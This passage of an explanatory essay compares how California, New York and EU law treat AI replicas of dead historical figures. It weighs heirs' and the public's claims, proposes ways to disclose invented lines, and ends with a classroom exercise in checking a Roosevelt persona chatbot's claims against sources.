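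| Example | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom text chatbot | The replica rule does not cover text. Using her name to sell the chatbot might require consent. | The replica rule does not cover text or people who weren't performers. Educational works are exempt from the rule on merchandise. | The supplier must make sure pupils know it is an AI. |
| Museum video | No consent needed, unless the museum passes it off as a real recording. | No consent needed. Even a performer's heirs could not object to a biographical work. | The museum must label it if it could seem authentic or truthful. |
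| Viral clip | Her heirs could claim at least $10,000, unless a court accepts the clip as satire or comment. | Her heirs have no claim under the replica rule. A performer's heirs might, unless the clip is parody. | Whoever posts it must label it. |

Under the EU's draft guidelines, a publicly available deepfake "should not be considered a purely personal non-professional activity" (quoted in Ravinote, 2026), so an exemption for personal use may not cover a clip that someone makes at home and posts publicly.

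The chatbot faces the lightest rules, although it is the only one of the three whose words nobody can check beforehand. If the museum's video showed George Washington instead, his heirs would have no claim in either state, and only the European labeling rule might apply. Under these laws, it makes no difference whether the historical figure held the opinion the AI expresses.

American courts might also strike down a stricter rule. Munshi explains that the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. This protection restricts governments but not companies, so OpenAI was free to block videos of King even if they were legal.

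### Should the family decide?

Heirs have the strongest case for control when the harm is personal. Bernice King and Zelda Williams were receiving degrading videos of their fathers, and the public would probably have lost little if OpenAI had blocked such videos from the start. Families may also know things about a person that are not in any archive.

But heirs have interests of their own. Suppose Henry Ford's descendants licensed a chatbot on condition that it expressed deep regret for his antisemitic articles. Pupils would get a doubtful account of Ford even though the family had consented. The family could also refuse permission to a museum that planned to quote the articles. This is why the exceptions for scholarship and biography matter.

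Giving heirs control over a dead person's words can even lead to more invented ones. The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. owns the copyright in his speeches and had already licensed the film rights to another project when Ava DuVernay directed *Selma* (2014), so she wrote new speeches in King's style.

Heirs can also disagree. California lets those who hold more than half of the rights decide for everyone, so two of three children could approve a video that the third finds unbearable. Some people have no heirs. Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved poet who appears in the Freedom Trucks, left no known descendants. An opt-out for estates does not protect her or the many enslaved people whose families were separated and whose names survive only in an owner's records.

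### Should anyone be free to use history?

The opposite view is that the dead belong to everyone's history and nobody should need permission to portray them. Biographers, novelists and satirists have always worked without it, and a family veto would mostly suppress unflattering portraits. The International Documentary Association stresses that the First Amendment gives documentaries strong protection against publicity claims. Letting a few companies decide whom people may depict is also risky. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, sympathises with King's family but worries that politicians could use similar pressure to stop people from using AI tools to mock them.

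A convincing fake that nobody complains about is the difficult case for this view. Grainy fake footage of King endorsing a present-day cause might be dignified enough that his family doesn't mind, yet it could mislead far more people than the clip with the jewellery. People can be free to portray King without being free to counterfeit a recording of him, and California's exception for biographical works already makes roughly that distinction.

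### Does the public have a claim of its own?

A third argument is that people who see or hear a fake have an interest in knowing which words are genuine, whether or not the heirs approve or any heirs exist. It is the only argument of the three that protects Wheatley, and it explains what is wrong with a flattering fake. The EU's labelling rule is the closest legal equivalent.

Requiring every line to come from a document would rule out too much. An exhibit on Harriet Tubman, for example, would be almost silent, because she could not write. Labels can also ruin a joke, which is why the EU relaxes its labeling rule for satire. And a portrayal can mislead even when every line is documented, if the maker picks only the flattering ones.

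These arguments can be combined. Heirs have a good claim to control the use of the dead in advertising and to block demeaning fakes of people they knew, but a poor claim to approve history lessons. Whoever makes a replica, with or without the family's permission, should tell the audience what is invented. Disclosure would cover most cases in schools and museums, but it is the requirement American law does least to enforce.

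### What the professions advise

The American Historical Association's 2025 principles on AI in history education do not prescribe a label for simulated figures. But under the association's older standards of professional conduct, historians should document their sources and leave a clear trail for others to follow. A museum could reasonably apply the same standard to a script.

In 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license archive material for films, published more specific guidelines for documentary makers on generative AI. The Alliance asks film-makers to keep a record of the AI material they use and to tell the audience about it.

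The 2021 documentary *Roadrunner* used an AI imitation of the late chef Anthony Bourdain's voice to read a few lines he had written but, as far as anyone knows, never recorded. The words were genuine, so checking the quotations would not have revealed a problem. Viewers objected because the film did not disclose that the voice was artificial. The director, Morgan Neville, said he had consulted Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, from whom Bourdain had separated, but she publicly denied approving the imitation. The dispute might have been much smaller if a caption had identified the voice as artificial.

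### Three ways to disclose

A general label, such as "This video was made with AI", is easy to add and may satisfy the EU's rule. It discloses that the picture is artificial but not whether the words are. The same label could appear on a video in which Adams reads his own letter and on one in which he repeats a modern slogan. General warnings also had little effect in the experiments with historical films.

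Marking documented and invented lines differently tells viewers which is which as they hear them. A museum could caption the figure's speech, putting genuine quotations in quotation marks and everything else in another colour. This resembles the specific warnings that worked in the film experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it on AI figures. The marking has to be accurate, because an invented line marked as genuine would be more convincing than an unmarked one. It also helps only viewers who look at the captions.

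The most thorough method is to publish the script with its sources. For a short video about Adams's defence of the British soldiers after the Boston Massacre, the script might include these lines:

| Line in the video | Status | Source or note |
|---|---|---|
| "Facts are stubborn things." | Quotation | Adams's speech at the soldiers' trial, December 1770 |
| "Defending those men was one of the best things I ever did for my country." | Paraphrase | Adams's diary, 5 March 1773, which calls it "one of the best Pieces of Service" |
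| "I could hear the crowd outside as I rose to speak." | Invented | Added by the writer to set the scene |

A table like this adds little work for a careful scriptwriter, who has to consult the documents anyway. Teachers can use it to prepare a class, and critics can argue about particular lines instead of guessing where they came from. The Founders Museum could have avoided much of the criticism of its Adams video by publishing one. Most visitors will never open the table, so it works best with marked captions. The label also needs to appear in the video image itself, because people who repost a clip don't include the museum's web page.

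A chatbot's developer has no script to publish but can publish the system prompt and the list of source documents. Software can also mark the quotations that match an archive, and everything else in a reply should count as unverified. If a persona chatbot's replies were labeled this way, most of its sentences would probably be marked unverified.

### A lesson in checking a chatbot

Teachers can turn this problem into an exercise, but a loosely planned one could backfire. In the film experiments, students who looked for errors still absorbed some of them. A safer lesson would give students the evidence first and end by correcting every false claim.

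Theodore Roosevelt's views on immigrants and the English language would suit a class of 13- or 14-year-olds, because no single document contains them all. His 1915 speech set no deadline, but later, during the First World War, he did call for immigrants to learn English within five years or leave the country. Before the lesson, the teacher asks a Roosevelt chatbot about the 1915 speech, then prints one conversation for the whole class. The lesson could then run as follows:

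1. Pupils read a page from Roosevelt's 1915 speech on the subject and note who wrote it, when and for what audience.
2. They read the chatbot's replies and underline each claim about what Roosevelt said, thought or felt.
3. In pairs, they look for a passage that supports each claim and copy out the exact words. They sort the claims into "supported", "contradicted" and "not in this document".
4. They choose one claim from the last group and decide where a historian would look next, such as his letters or newspaper articles.
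5. They rewrite one reply so that it includes only what the evidence supports, and says so where the evidence runs out.
6. The teacher goes through every claim and gives the correct version of each false one.

Suppose the chatbot says, "In that speech I insisted that every newcomer have the chance to learn our language. I gave them five years, and I was sorry to see any of them go." The speech supports the first sentence. Neither the five-year limit nor the sorrow appears in it, so pupils should sort both as "not in this document" rather than "contradicted". In the fourth step, a pupil who checks Roosevelt's wartime writing for the Kansas City Star will find the five-year demand, a real position that the chatbot attributed to the wrong speech. The claim that he was sorry to see people go remains unsupported unless someone finds a source.

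A week later, the teacher can ask the pupils what Roosevelt said about learning English and how they know. If some answer "five years" and cite the 1915 speech, they have remembered the chatbot's version and forgotten the correction.
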